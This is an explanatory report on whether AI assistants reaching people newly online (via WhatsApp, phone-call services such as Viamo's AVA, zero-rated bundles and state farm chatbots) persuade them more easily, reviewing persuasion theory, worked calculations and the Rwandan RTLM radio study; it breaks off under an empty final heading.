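# Deploying Persuasive AI to People Newly Online with Little Media Exposure

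## Who is coming online and how AI assistants reach them

An AI assistant is a program that answers people in conversation, by text or voice. It runs on a large language model, a statistical model that has learned from a vast amount of text which words tend to follow others. ChatGPT, from the US company OpenAI, and Meta AI, from the company that owns Facebook and WhatsApp, are widely used examples. AI assistants can inform people about a crop disease, a vaccine or a political party, and can also change what people think about these subjects.

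AI assistants are reaching communities whose members came online recently, often on a cheap or shared phone, and who may have seen little advertising, campaigning or other persuasive media. A common worry is that these people are easier to persuade or mislead than people who have lived with such media for decades. If they are, companies and governments may need to deploy assistants and seek consent differently in these communities. The evidence comes from several fields, including economics, psychology and development research, and little of it addresses the question directly.

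The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, were using the internet in November 2026, up from 6.1 billion a year earlier (ITU, 2026). Another 2 billion remain offline. The yearly rise of roughly 200 million gives some idea of how fast people are coming online, but ITU does not record when each person began, so the total number of newly online users is unknown.

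In high-income countries 93 per cent of people use the internet, compared with 32 per cent in low-income countries. Use is also higher among men (79 per cent) than women (74 per cent), and in cities (82 per cent) than in the countryside (63 per cent). ITU's 2025 edition found that 96 per cent of people offline lived in low- and middle-income countries. The same edition put internet use in low-income countries at 23 per cent, but ITU revises its earlier estimates as new data come in, so the difference between 23 and 32 per cent does not measure one year's growth.

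About 97 per cent of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network, which implies that more than 1.7 billion of the 2 billion people offline could pick up a signal. Cost is one obstacle to getting online. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data package costs 6.1 per cent of average national income per person, three times the 2 per cent that ITU treats as affordable. Another obstacle is the lack of a handset. In low-income countries, only 57 per cent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone of any kind. An assistant that needs no data allowance, or no smartphone, can therefore reach people whom the ordinary internet has not.

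### Four routes to a first assistant

The simplest way for AI assistants to reach people is through a messaging app they already have. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says WhatsApp has more than 3 billion monthly users, and Meta has built its own assistant into the app, according to PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly*. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 93 per cent of prompts to Meta AI come through WhatsApp, according to a study of Meta's economic impact cited in TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026).

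Advertisers pay for most of this. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's typed and spoken conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads and posts it shows them in most regions. Someone who chats about hiking may see ads for boots. Meta excludes conversations about health, religion, politics and several other sensitive subjects from ad targeting. It also does not carry WhatsApp chats over to a person's other Meta accounts unless that person has linked the accounts, and a newcomer who has only WhatsApp has no Facebook or Instagram feed for those chats to affect. The policy covers the ads and posts around the assistant, not paid content inside its answers.

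Meta also decides which assistants people can find on WhatsApp. In October 2025 it changed its business terms to shut out companies whose main service is an AI assistant, though a business may still use AI to support some other service, as the law firm TLT notes in *AI chatbots and competition law*. In March 2026 Meta readmitted rivals for a fee. The European Commission treated the fee as equivalent, at first sight, to a ban, and ordered free access while its antitrust investigation continues (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The restriction still applies elsewhere. In December 2026 Meta gave Twin, a Paris startup, 30 days to stop running its assistant on WhatsApp everywhere except the European Economic Area, Türkiye and Brazil, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Meta Gives French AI Assistant Twin 30 Days to Leave WhatsApp*. Under these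 terms, Meta's assistant is the only general-purpose one available in the app to WhatsApp users in low-income countries.

People without a smartphone can reach an assistant with an ordinary phone call. *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (Deshpande, 2025), written for the mobile operators' association GSMA, describes Ask Viamo Anything (AVA), a service run in Zambia by the social enterprise Viamo. A customer of the operator MTN dials 667, picks AVA from a spoken menu and asks a question aloud in English. Software turns the speech into text, passes it to ChatGPT and reads the reply back, and the caller can then ask a follow-up. Between May 2023 and January 2025, about 36,000 people asked some 614,000 questions. Callers who have never used the internet can therefore talk with ChatGPT while ITU still counts them among the 2 billion people offline.

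Callers get ten free calls a month, after which MTN charges a small amount. Most of the money comes from donors, aid agencies, governments and companies that fund Viamo or buy its services. These services include campaigns to persuade people to change their behaviour, mostly for purposes such as preventing HIV. *'Ask Viamo Anything' Combines AI with Basic Mobile Calls*, an early company release about AVA on Business Wire, compares the business to Google's because organisations and companies pay to "engage with and activate" Viamo's users.

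Viamo and its clients agree on behavioural goals, then write the older recorded messages on the 667 line around those goals, and government agencies approve the messages. AVA's answers come from ChatGPT. Viamo filters out questions it considers harmful or sensitive, using rules it draws up with its clients, but Deshpande reports that Viamo does not fully control the quality of the replies.

Viamo's *CEO's Annual Letter* describes the change as a transfer of agency from institutions to users, since donors and aid organisations used to set both the topics and the messages. That seems right about the topics, which callers now choose, but it is less clear for the answers. Viamo offers on its current product page, *Voice AI at population scale*, to bring approved content, specialist AI agents and partners' services into the conversation, and an institution can pay for the deployment.

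Phone-call assistants may soon be far more common. In June 2026, the Indian operator Reliance Jio announced an AI agent that works inside normal calls without an app. Kanchwala (2026), in *Reliance Jio Introduces Native AI Voice Agent To Phone Calls*, reported plans to offer it to more than 500 million users. Jio's agent mainly summarises calls and makes bookings, so it is a less obvious source of advice than AVA.

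Telecom companies provide a third route by bundling an assistant with a phone plan. In the summer of 2026, Vodafone Türkiye began letting customers use ChatGPT without drawing on their data allowance, and more than a million activated the package in the first month, according to Telecompaper's *Vodafone Turkiye tops 1 million ChatGPT package users in one month*. Letting customers use chosen services without paying for the data is called zero-rating, and Facebook used it earlier to spread in poorer countries. Vodafone forgoes the data charge and chooses which assistant to exempt, while OpenAI controls how that assistant answers. Many of these customers will have used the internet for years, so the activations overstate the number of newcomers. But for people who have to ration their data, an assistant that uses none of it has a large advantage over a search engine or news site that does, and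 checking an answer elsewhere may cost them more than getting it.

A bundle can also charge customers and give them a choice of models. Telecompaper's *Grameenphone integrates major AI models into MyGP platform with OneAI launch* describes an operator in Bangladesh that lets customers use their phone balance to pay for one subscription to several competing models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek.

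Governments and charities run their own advice services. The Indian state of Maharashtra offers farmers a chatbot called MahaVISTAAR, which answers spoken or typed questions in local languages about pests, prices and weather. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) reports more than 3 million downloads within a few months. The state runs the service under its own AI policy for agriculture, and a partnership between Korea and the World Bank helped it bring in specialists to tune the system. MahaVISTAAR draws its answers from research institutes and India's Department of Agriculture and shows farmers its sources, so public bodies control the content much more tightly than Viamo controls AVA's.

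State control may also make it harder for a farmer to disregard a suggestion about fertiliser, whether or not it is sound, because it comes from the institution that hands out the subsidies. The next step planned for MahaVISTAAR is to help farmers fill in forms for benefit payments. In Kerala, a similar platform called KATHIR advises farmers and also helps officials identify them, estimate their yields and target support.

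### Newly online, inexperienced, unlettered, poor

Being newly online, having little media exposure, having low literacy and being poor can occur separately, though discussions of these users often conflate them. Media exposure is how much advertising, news, campaigning and other persuasive content a person has already seen or heard, through any channel. A young woman in Lagos with her first smartphone may have watched television commercials all her life. An old man who cannot read may have followed every election on the radio since independence, and a poor labourer may have been on Facebook for ten years.

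The distinctions matter because each condition could make someone easier to persuade for a different reason. A person who cannot read has fewer ways to check a claim. A poor person may knowingly take a chance on a doubtful offer because the money would mean so much. Training people to recognise sales tactics would help with neither problem, because neither comes from inexperience with persuasion. If a study found villagers more persuadable than city dwellers, any of the four conditions could explain the difference.

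Many people meeting an assistant for the first time are also young, which can make it hard to tell inexperience with media from inexperience in general. Worldwide, 86 per cent of people aged 15 to 24 use the internet, against 74 per cent of everyone else. In one count of AVA's daily users, 37 per cent were under 18 and another 41 per cent were between 18 and 24, although callers report their own ages and often share phones.

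A complete lack of media exposure is probably rare. Radio has reached rural areas of Africa and Asia for decades, and many people who are newly online grew up with it. In Zambia, news from the national broadcaster was the most popular category on Viamo's recorded service between 2015 and 2024, making up 29 per cent of what callers listened to. Deshpande suggests that callers treat the line as an alternative to radio or television. IFPRI's *Listening at scale* (2026) describes how agricultural researchers use local radio as a guide to what farmers are worried about. These are only indications, and there seems to be no worldwide count of people with no media at all. The kind of exposure also varies. Someone who has listened to a state broadcaster for thirty years has heard many official messages, but perhaps very few advertisements or messages from rival parties.

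### Persuasion and added vulnerability

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, by fair or unfair means. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of the evidence, defines it somewhat more narrowly as a message from a sender who has at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. This definition excludes payment and coercion but includes messages whether or not they inform. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing a person's reasoning, for example through false urgency or hidden aims. An assistant that explains why an HIV test is worth having is persuading. If it falsely adds that free testing ends tonight, it is manipulating, even though the goal is good.

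Everyone can be persuaded to some extent. The claim about newcomers is that they are more vulnerable, meaning that the same message changes the beliefs or behaviour of inexperienced people more than those of experienced people. Researchers could test this by recruiting people with little media exposure and people with a lot, matched as closely as possible on age, income and schooling, and randomly choosing who in each group hears the message. The effect in each group is the difference between those who heard the message and those who did not. Added vulnerability is the effect among the inexperienced minus the effect among the experienced, and it could be zero or negative. Penh (2025), in *AI‐Powered Social Media for Development in Low‐ and Middle‐Income Countries*, says it is "yet unknown" how human cognition and culture in these countries interact with AI persuasion.

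Economists often express the effect of a message as a persuasion rate, the share of people reached who change their behaviour because of it, among those who would not have acted anyway. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the formula as

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

where

- f is the persuasion rate, in per cent;
- T is the treatment group, which the persuader targets, and C is the control group;
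- yT and yC are the shares of each group that take the action;
- eT and eC are the shares of each group that actually receive the message;
- y0 is the share that would take the action if there were no message at all.

The first fraction corrects for targeted people who never get the message and untargeted people who do. The second corrects for people who needed no persuading.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a health ministry promotes an assistant that recommends a vaccine in some villages and not in others. In the first set of villages 60 per cent of people hear the advice and 40 per cent get vaccinated. In the second, 10 per cent hear it, perhaps on a visiting relative's phone, and 30 per cent get vaccinated. Nobody observes y0 directly, because a few people in the control villages heard the advice too, but it follows from the other numbers: y0 = yC − eC × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) = 0.30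 − 0.10 × 0.10/0.50 = 0.28. The persuasion rate is then 100 × 0.10/0.50 × 1/0.72, or about 28 per cent. (That y0 is also 28 per cent is a coincidence.)

Counting people gives the same answer. Of every 1,000 people in the first villages, 600 hear the advice. About 168 of them would have got the vaccine anyway, which leaves 432 to persuade. Vaccinations rise from the 280 expected without the advice to 400, and the extra 120 are about 28 per cent of the 432.

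The calculation assumes that who hears the message is random and that the rate is the same for everyone. People who choose to call an assistant may be the most ready to act on its advice, which would violate both assumptions. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual formula often overstates the true causal rate.

Which of two groups seems easier to persuade can also depend on the measure. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an experiment in which a women's clothing retailer sent some customers 17 catalogues instead of 12 over eight months. The number of purchases rose by 14 per cent among infrequent buyers and by only 5 per cent among frequent ones, but the persuasion rate, which here concerns whether a customer bought anything at all, was higher for frequent buyers, at 7.0 per cent against 4.3 per cent. The same problem would arise in comparing newcomers to an assistant with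 experienced users. Newcomers may start from a much lower level of vaccination, saving or voting, and a large percentage rise from a low level can come from only a few people changing what they do.

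## Theory: would inexperience with media make people easier to persuade?

Inexperience with media could make people easier to persuade in at least four ways. They may know less about how persuaders work, and they may never have had to defend some of their beliefs against an argument. They may also have no other source to check a claim against, or they may misunderstand what an AI assistant is. Some psychologists argue, however, that people everywhere are hard to persuade by default, in which case inexperience might make no difference or even make people more stubborn.

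### Knowing how persuaders work

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, pointed out that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about it. Persuasion knowledge is what a person knows about how and why others try to persuade, and how to respond. Someone who gets a call about a prize may know that such callers want money, that the deadline is probably invented and that it is safe to hang up. Recognising a tactic changes what it means to the listener. In an example from Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, a person may listen politely to the first few telephone sales calls, but later hears "limited time offer" as part of a script.

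Listeners also draw on what they know about the topic and about the speaker, as Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026) explain in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*. A farmer who knows her pests can reject bad advice on spraying even if she has no idea how salespeople work. Persuasion knowledge matters most when listeners know little about the topic and the speaker, as when a newcomer asks an assistant about an unfamiliar subject.

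Persuasion knowledge grows as children's thinking matures and as people encounter more persuasion, according to Nelson's *JUS Media Programme Building Persuasion Knowledge with Subvertising*. People also encounter persuasion outside advertising, so those who have seen few ads aren't necessarily at a disadvantage. Children between six and twelve get constant practice at persuasion with their parents and friends, according to *The Development of Persuasion Knowledge*, a set of University of Oregon course notes. An adult who has bargained in markets, dealt with moneylenders and listened to candidates' speeches has learned a lot about persuasion without any media.

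Such a person may still lack knowledge of a particular medium. Isaac and Calder (2023), in *Persuasion Knowledge in an Evolving Media Landscape*, argue that persuasion knowledge must include understanding how marketers use each medium, because they now embed so much of their content in entertainment and news. By the same reasoning, forty years of watching television may be poor preparation for using an AI assistant. Americans have presumably seen a great deal of advertising, yet a short warning that AI can be prompted to persuade cut the AI's persuasive effect on them by about half (Orchinik and Rand, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 2026). Apparently, whatever they knew about persuasion had not come to mind without the warning.

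Persuasion knowledge also doesn't always protect people. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), which pools earlier studies, reports that such knowledge usually makes people resist more and think less of the marketer, but that results vary considerably. Wood and Quinn note in *Forewarned and forearmed* (2003) that warnings that reveal a message's topic and the side it takes can even make people more susceptible.

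### What suspicion is worth

A small calculation shows how much persuasion knowledge could matter. Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true. The speaker may be an informer, who is right about the claim 90 per cent of the time, or an advocate, who always says it is true. A listener who never suspects an advocate becomes 90 per cent confident in the claim when the speaker says it is true.

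Now take a listener who thinks an advocate and an informer equally likely. Of 1,000 such claims, 500 are true. Advocates speak about 250 of these and always say yes, while informers speak about the other 250 and say yes to 225, making 475. For the 500 false claims, advocates say yes 250 times and informers, by mistake, 25 times, making 275. The listener hears yes 750 times in all, and the claim is true in 475 of these cases, or about 63 per cent. More generally, if the listener puts the probability of an advocate at a, then

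P(true | yes) = (0.9 + 0.1a)/(1 + a)

which falls from 90 per cent when a is 0 to 50 per cent when a is 1. The same yes has moved the trusting listener by 40 points and the suspicious one by 13. If the first is a newcomer and the second an experienced media user, added vulnerability is about 27 points.

The suspicious listener still changes their estimate when they can trust the source. An advocate never says no, so a no must come from an informer, and both listeners then lower their estimates to 10 per cent.

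A suspicious farmer misses out on money when the speaker is an informer. Suppose the claim is that a treatment will save a crop. If it works, the farmer ends up 100 rupees better off, and if it fails she ends up 300 worse off, so she should buy only if she is more than 75 per cent sure. The trusting farmer buys after every yes, while the suspicious farmer, who is only 63 per cent sure after a yes, never buys. With an informer, the trusting farmer gains an average of 60 rupees per yes (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300), or 30 per question, because an informer says yes half the time. The suspicious farmer forgoes this gain. With an advocate, the trusting farmer loses an average of 100 rupees per question (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 300), and the suspicious farmer loses nothing.

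Trusting speakers therefore benefits listeners as long as fewer than 30 in 130 speakers, or about 23 per cent, are advocates. A government that taught farmers to suspect every assistant could leave them poorer if most assistants gave sound advice. The calculation also shows that added vulnerability is not always harmful, since vulnerability here means how much people change their minds, whether or not they move towards the truth.

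The arithmetic doesn't measure how suspicious newcomers are to begin with. A person who has lost money to several cheats may start with a very high a, whether or not they have a television. Unlike the advocate in the example, real advocates also give reasons, and they may sometimes say no to earn trust.

### Never having had to defend a belief

People can also be vulnerable because nobody has ever challenged what they believe. The psychologist William McGuire compared them to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who seems healthy but has no resistance to disease. He proposed inoculating people by presenting a few arguments against the belief and refuting them, so that they could better resist a stronger attack later.

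McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested this on 168 students at the University of Illinois. He chose four health beliefs that students rarely questioned, such as the need to brush one's teeth after every meal, and told the students they were taking a test of analytical reading. Students who read nothing about a belief rated it 12.44 on average on a 15-point scale. Reading a 600-word attack on the belief lowered the average to 9.94, but only to 12.16 if students had first read a refutation of the same arguments.

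In this experiment, the refutation alone gave no protection against new arguments (9.96), although McGuire's earlier studies had found some. Students who also read arguments in favour of the belief did better (11.25), while those who read only the arguments in favour got little protection (10.54). People who have heard an official message many times, but never a reply to it, may be in much the same position as this last group.

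Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated one of McGuire's early inoculation experiments with 679 Dutch students. An attack on a belief weakened it by 2.22 points among unprepared students and by 1.40 among inoculated students. In a pilot with 56 students, none of the beliefs McGuire had used still had nearly everyone's agreement. Fransen and colleagues suggest that people now meet so many conflicting opinions that they take less for granted. If so, communities with less media may hold more beliefs that nobody has challenged. But the pilot cannot separate the effect of media from everything else that changed in sixty years. For example, one of the original beliefs was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray for tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend in countries where the disease is rare.

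Neither experiment included people with little media exposure. McGuire's students lived among newspapers, radio and television and were still easy to argue out of their belief in brushing their teeth. The theory therefore concerns which beliefs are easy to change more than which people are easy to persuade. A villager who has never seen an advertisement may have argued about land, religion and marriage all her life, and would be well prepared to defend her views on those subjects to an assistant. She might be unprepared to defend vaccines if everyone she knows accepts them. Inoculation protects false beliefs as well as true ones, so a lack of practice in defending a dangerous folk remedy would make it easier for an assistant to talk her out of it.

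### No second source, and the wrong idea of the first

A listener with no skill at spotting persuaders can still undo a persuader's effect if she can ask someone else. In the example above, the trusting listener was at 90 per cent after hearing yes. If a second informer, just as reliable as the first and independent of it, says no, she returns to 50 per cent. The suspicious listener, if she trusts this second informer, falls to 16 per cent.

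A zero-rated assistant doesn't use up a person's data allowance, but checking its answers elsewhere may require paid data. This barrier has more to do with money than inexperience, since someone who has used the internet for twenty years faces it too when their data runs out.

Newcomers may also have the wrong idea of what an assistant is. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) uses the term "mental model" for a user's assumptions about what a system knows, how it produces its answers and whose interests it serves. A listener who believes that an assistant is right 99 per cent of the time, and does not suspect it of arguing for a side, will become 99 per cent confident in a claim when the assistant says it is true, even if the assistant is right only 90 per cent of the time.

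Mistaken beliefs about an assistant can also make people trust it too little. Wardle and her co-authors examined conversations in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants resisted because they thought the chatbot was gullible, and one complained that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Similarly, a newcomer who takes an assistant for the voice of a distrusted government may ignore good advice. Experienced users misunderstand assistants too, so such misunderstandings make newcomers more vulnerable only if newcomers err on the side of trust more often than experienced users do.

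### The case that people are hard to persuade

All four mechanisms assume that people will believe much of what they hear unless something stops them. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that people have a natural defense against being misled. People depend on what others tell them, but speakers often gain by misleading. If listeners believed everything, liars would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. Since people still listen to one another, they must be able to tell good information from bad well enough to benefit on average. The paper calls this ability epistemic vigilance and proposes that it evolved together with human communication.

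Vigilance towards the source involves judging whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and vigilance towards the content involves checking whether a claim fits what the listener already believes. Both start early and don't require exposure to advertising. Infants of 16 months notice when someone uses a familiar word wrongly, three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest person will give false information.

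Some experiments had seemed to show the reverse. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues gave people made-up statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When people were distracted during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true, which suggested that people believe a statement first and need extra effort to doubt it. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When another team used statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared.

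Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, develops the argument in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He reviews propaganda, election campaigns, advertising and preaching, and concludes that most attempts at mass persuasion fail, or succeed only with people who already leaned that way. He also disputes the old idea that vigilance develops late and depends on education. In his account, people who cannot judge a message reject it by default, because they need good arguments or grounds for trust before they will change their minds. A farmer who cannot tell whether an assistant is reliable would therefore keep farming as before. If Mercier is right, newcomers could well be less vulnerable than people with more media experience, and their more common mistake would be to ignore sound advice.

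Mercier accepts that people believe many falsehoods that seem plausible and have little consequence for them. An assistant that gives plausible, low-stakes advice may therefore meet hardly any resistance from anyone.

### Would vigilance work on a machine?

Vigilance evolved for human speakers, and only part of it clearly carries over to an AI assistant. Listeners should be able to check an assistant's claims as well as a person's, because they can compare either with what they already know. But this only works if they know something relevant. A farmer is more likely to notice bad advice about her own maize than the wrong dose of an unfamiliar drug.

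Judging the source is more difficult. Listeners often rely on quick general impressions. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged strangers' trustworthiness from photographs. Judgements made after a tenth of a second correlated strongly (0.73) with those made with no time limit, although nobody knows how accurate either were. On a phone line, the caller can judge only by voice and style of speaking. A person's fluent and detailed answer about vaccines is some evidence of training, but a language model can be just as fluent when it is wrong. A good answer from the model about pests also does not guarantee a good one about medicines.

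Goodwill is even harder to assess, because the listener needs to know whose interests the words serve. Everyone understands that a shopkeeper wants to sell. But a caller to Viamo's line in Zambia hears a single voice, even though Viamo, its clients and OpenAI all helped determine what it can say.

People also keep one another honest by remembering who misled them. Sperber (2013) argues in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that human testimony is reliable largely because listeners are vigilant. A neighbour who gives bad advice loses standing in the village, but an assistant has no such standing, and the company that runs it may hardly notice if one district stops trusting it.

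Vigilance also works poorly on information that spreads through whole populations, where Sperber and colleagues think people often accept a source's reputation "for want of a better choice". Talking to an assistant feels private, but the same model may be answering the entire village. If ten neighbours ask it the same question and compare notes, their agreement will look like ten separate opinions even though it all comes from one source. A group listening together on a shared phone might at least include someone who disagreed.

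Vigilance is thus probably weaker against an assistant than against a neighbour, even among experienced media users. Vonschallen and colleagues make the related point that the persuasion knowledge model was designed for human persuaders and did not allow for a machine that can adapt its own personality. Newcomers would be more vulnerable only if experienced people had learned something useful that newcomers had not, for example by catching an assistant in a confident mistake. They would need experience with assistants to learn this, and a lifetime of watching television does not provide it.

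### Is the worry itself biased?

People who worry about newcomers may overestimate how easily they are persuaded. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison argued in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983) that people tend to expect a message to influence others more than themselves. He described an incident on Iwo Jima in which Japanese planes dropped leaflets urging Black American troops, who had white officers, not to fight in a white man's war. Commanders withdrew the unit the next day. A historian who looked into the case found no sign that the leaflets had affected the soldiers, but they seemed to have affected the officers, who feared how the soldiers would respond.

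Later surveys have found the same pattern many times. It could lead experts to exaggerate how easily villagers are persuaded and underestimate how easily they would be persuaded themselves. Both errors would make experts overestimate villagers' added vulnerability.

In *The Next Billion Users* (2019), a book about internet users in poorer countries, the anthropologist Payal Arora objects to treating these users as a separate kind of person, simpler or more virtuous than others and in need of guidance. She found that they spent much of their time online on entertainment, friendship and romance, as people do in rich countries, whereas aid agencies and technology companies had expected them to look up crop prices and health advice. A teenager who hides an online romance from her family already understands something about audiences and concealed motives.

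Davison and Arora give good reasons not to assume that people new to the internet are naive, or to rely on the intuitions of officials or designers in place of measurements. But a biased worry can still be correct. The third-person effect concerns what people expect messages to do, and does not establish that newcomers and experienced users respond alike. Skill at flirting or finding films online does not necessarily help a person notice that a donor has paid for a health message. Neither criticism bears on the cost of a second opinion, which depends on the price of data rather than anyone's intelligence.

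### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations lead to different predictions about when newcomers will be easier to persuade than experienced media users and what would eliminate the difference.

| Explanation | When newcomers should be easier to persuade | What should narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Little persuasion knowledge | When the speaker's interest is not obvious, whether the speaker is a person or an assistant | Telling both groups who is behind the message and why |
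| Little practice at defending a belief | On subjects that their community has never disputed | Refuting sample arguments on that subject |
| No second source | Some days later, once experienced users have had time to check | Giving both groups free access to an independent source |
| Mistaken idea of the assistant | When an assistant gives the advice, but not when a known person does | Explaining how the assistant works and who controls it |
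| Vigilance by default | Never, and they may be harder to persuade | There is no gap to narrow |

One experiment could test several of these predictions. It would give people the same advice through either an assistant or a health worker, with or without a statement of who paid for it, and ask them what they believe immediately afterwards and a week later. It should include people who have watched television for decades but are new to the internet, as well as people new to both. If the two groups respond similarly to the assistant, after allowing for age, schooling and income, then familiarity with older media offers little protection. If the television viewers are harder to persuade, and the difference disappears when everyone knows who paid, then persuasion knowledge is the most likely explanation.

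## Natural experiments: the arrival of radio and television

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment, but radio and television reached some communities before others, partly by accident. A natural experiment uses accidental differences like these, such as a hill that blocks a radio signal, in place of random assignment. Natural experiments in Rwanda and Germany provide fairly good evidence that broadcasts changed what some people did. They provide much less evidence about inexperience, because they compare people who could receive a station with people who could not, and rarely compare new listeners with experienced ones.

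### Hills in place of random assignment

Simply comparing places with and without radio can mislead, because station owners put transmitters where they expect large or sympathetic audiences. Researchers can avoid this problem by using differences in reception caused by hills. A signal weakens with distance, and high ground between the transmitter and the receiver can block it. Of two villages at the same altitude and equally far from a transmitter, one may have good reception while the other has none because it is behind a ridge.

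Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to estimate how far the station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) increased participation in the 1994 genocide. In simplified form, the equation was

log(h) = βr + controls + error

where

- h is the number of people prosecuted for genocide violence in a village;
- r is the share of the village's area with RTLM reception, from 0 to 1;
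- β is the effect of reception, so that going from no coverage to full coverage multiplies h by e^β;
- the controls include the village's distance from the transmitter, its height, how hilly it is and which commune (the next larger administrative unit) it belongs to.

The control for communes means that the equation compares villages with others nearby, which are likely to have similar politics and history.

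For β to be a causal effect, whether a ridge blocks the signal must be unrelated to other causes of violence, given the controls. Reception must affect violence only through what RTLM broadcast, and it must not affect how researchers measure violence, for instance by encouraging witnesses to come forward. Listeners may also carry messages into villages without a signal, so researchers have to allow for indirect exposure in the comparison villages.

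Even if all this holds, β is the effect of being exposed to a station. To find the effect of inexperience, a researcher would also need to know how much media the people in each village had met before. If n is 1 for villages with little earlier media exposure and 0 for the rest, the equation becomes

log(h) = βr + ηn + δ(r × n) + controls + error

η allows for inexperienced villages being more or less violent anyway, and δ is the added vulnerability, measured as a proportional change. Yanagizawa-Drott had no measure of n.

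### RTLM and the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists who had seized control of Rwanda's government led a campaign to exterminate the Tutsi minority. At least 500,000 people died. Militias did much of the killing, but hundreds of thousands of ordinary civilians also took part, often attacking people from their own village.

Hutu hardliners had set up RTLM in July 1993, and it quickly became the most popular station in the country. After the coup in April 1994 it was in effect the voice of the new government. Its presenters called Tutsis cockroaches, urged listeners to kill them and presented the killing as self-defence. They also made it clear that the authorities would not punish people for killing Tutsis or taking their property. Few people in the countryside read newspapers, so for most of them radio was the only source of news.

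Yanagizawa-Drott obtained the position and power of RTLM's two transmitters from the government's broadcasting agency. One stood on Mount Muhe in the north-west and the other in the capital, Kigali. He then used radio engineers' software to predict, for every 90-metre square of the country, whether an ordinary receiver could pick up the station. He measured violence using the records of the local gacaca courts, which Rwanda set up in 2001 to try people accused of taking part in the genocide. These courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly as members of militias, and about 433,000 for violence as individuals. After he matched the records by village name, 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages remained.

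Full coverage raised the number of people prosecuted by 62 to 69 per cent compared with no coverage, but few villages came close to full coverage. A more typical difference between villages (one standard deviation, or about 23 percentage points of coverage) raised prosecutions by 12 to 13 per cent.

Several checks support a causal reading. Within communes, RTLM reception was not significantly related to any village characteristic Yanagizawa-Drott could measure. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the far less extreme state station, had no significant effect on prosecutions, so radio access alone does not seem to explain the result. A household survey from 1999 and 2000, which does not depend on whom the courts chose to prosecute, also showed that mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more of their children, particularly sons.

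Militia violence also rose in villages whose neighbours could hear RTLM. When coverage among people living within ten kilometres was one standard deviation higher (18 percentage points), militia prosecutions were about 48 per cent higher. Coverage beyond ten kilometres had no detectable effect. Perpetrators interviewed by other researchers described enthusiastic militiamen arriving from surrounding hills and pressuring local men to join in, which would explain the pattern.

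Yanagizawa-Drott then estimated that about 51,000 fewer people, or 10 per cent of all those prosecuted, would have taken part if RTLM had never broadcast. Some 22,000 of these were militia cases, of which about 16,000 were due to spillover from neighbouring villages and only 6,000 to reception in the village itself. The remaining cases, a little under 30,000, were individual violence, for which he found no spillover, so direct reception accounted for most of the total.

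RTLM probably drew many people into the killing, but the true number could be well above or below 51,000. More than half of that figure comes from the estimate for individual violence, which was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The spillover estimate also has a wide margin of error.

The result does not imply that these people were gullible. Much of what RTLM said about Tutsis was false, but listeners were right if they concluded that the government would let them kill and loot and might treat those who refused as traitors. Militias and soldiers killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the campaign. Listeners with long experience of advertising would have faced the same threat.

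Listeners were not new to radio either. Many had listened to Radio Rwanda for years, and Yanagizawa-Drott reports that they distrusted it but regarded RTLM as a credible source of news. They did distinguish between the stations, but they trusted the worse one. They may have lacked experience of stations competing for their loyalty, since Radio Rwanda had been the only station in the country until 1993.

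### Did schooling protect listeners?

RTLM had less effect on violence in places with more schooling. Where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was one standard deviation (six percentage points) higher, the effect of full coverage on total violence was about half as large. The result was much the same for literacy. Yanagizawa-Drott calls this evidence suggestive. It comes from averages for whole communes, so it doesn't establish that the less educated people within a commune were the ones who responded.

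Schooling seemed to protect people from RTLM's influence, even though Rwandan schools had taught a history full of ethnic stereotypes that could have made educated people more receptive to it. Yanagizawa-Drott's preferred explanation is that people who could read had access to at least 30 independent newspapers that did not side with the governing parties. If so, a second source protected them, and someone who had listened to the radio for decades but could not read would have been as exposed as someone new to it. Educated people may also have differed in other ways, such as having better jobs and more to lose, although he did account for differences in wealth.

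### Two objections to the radio estimate

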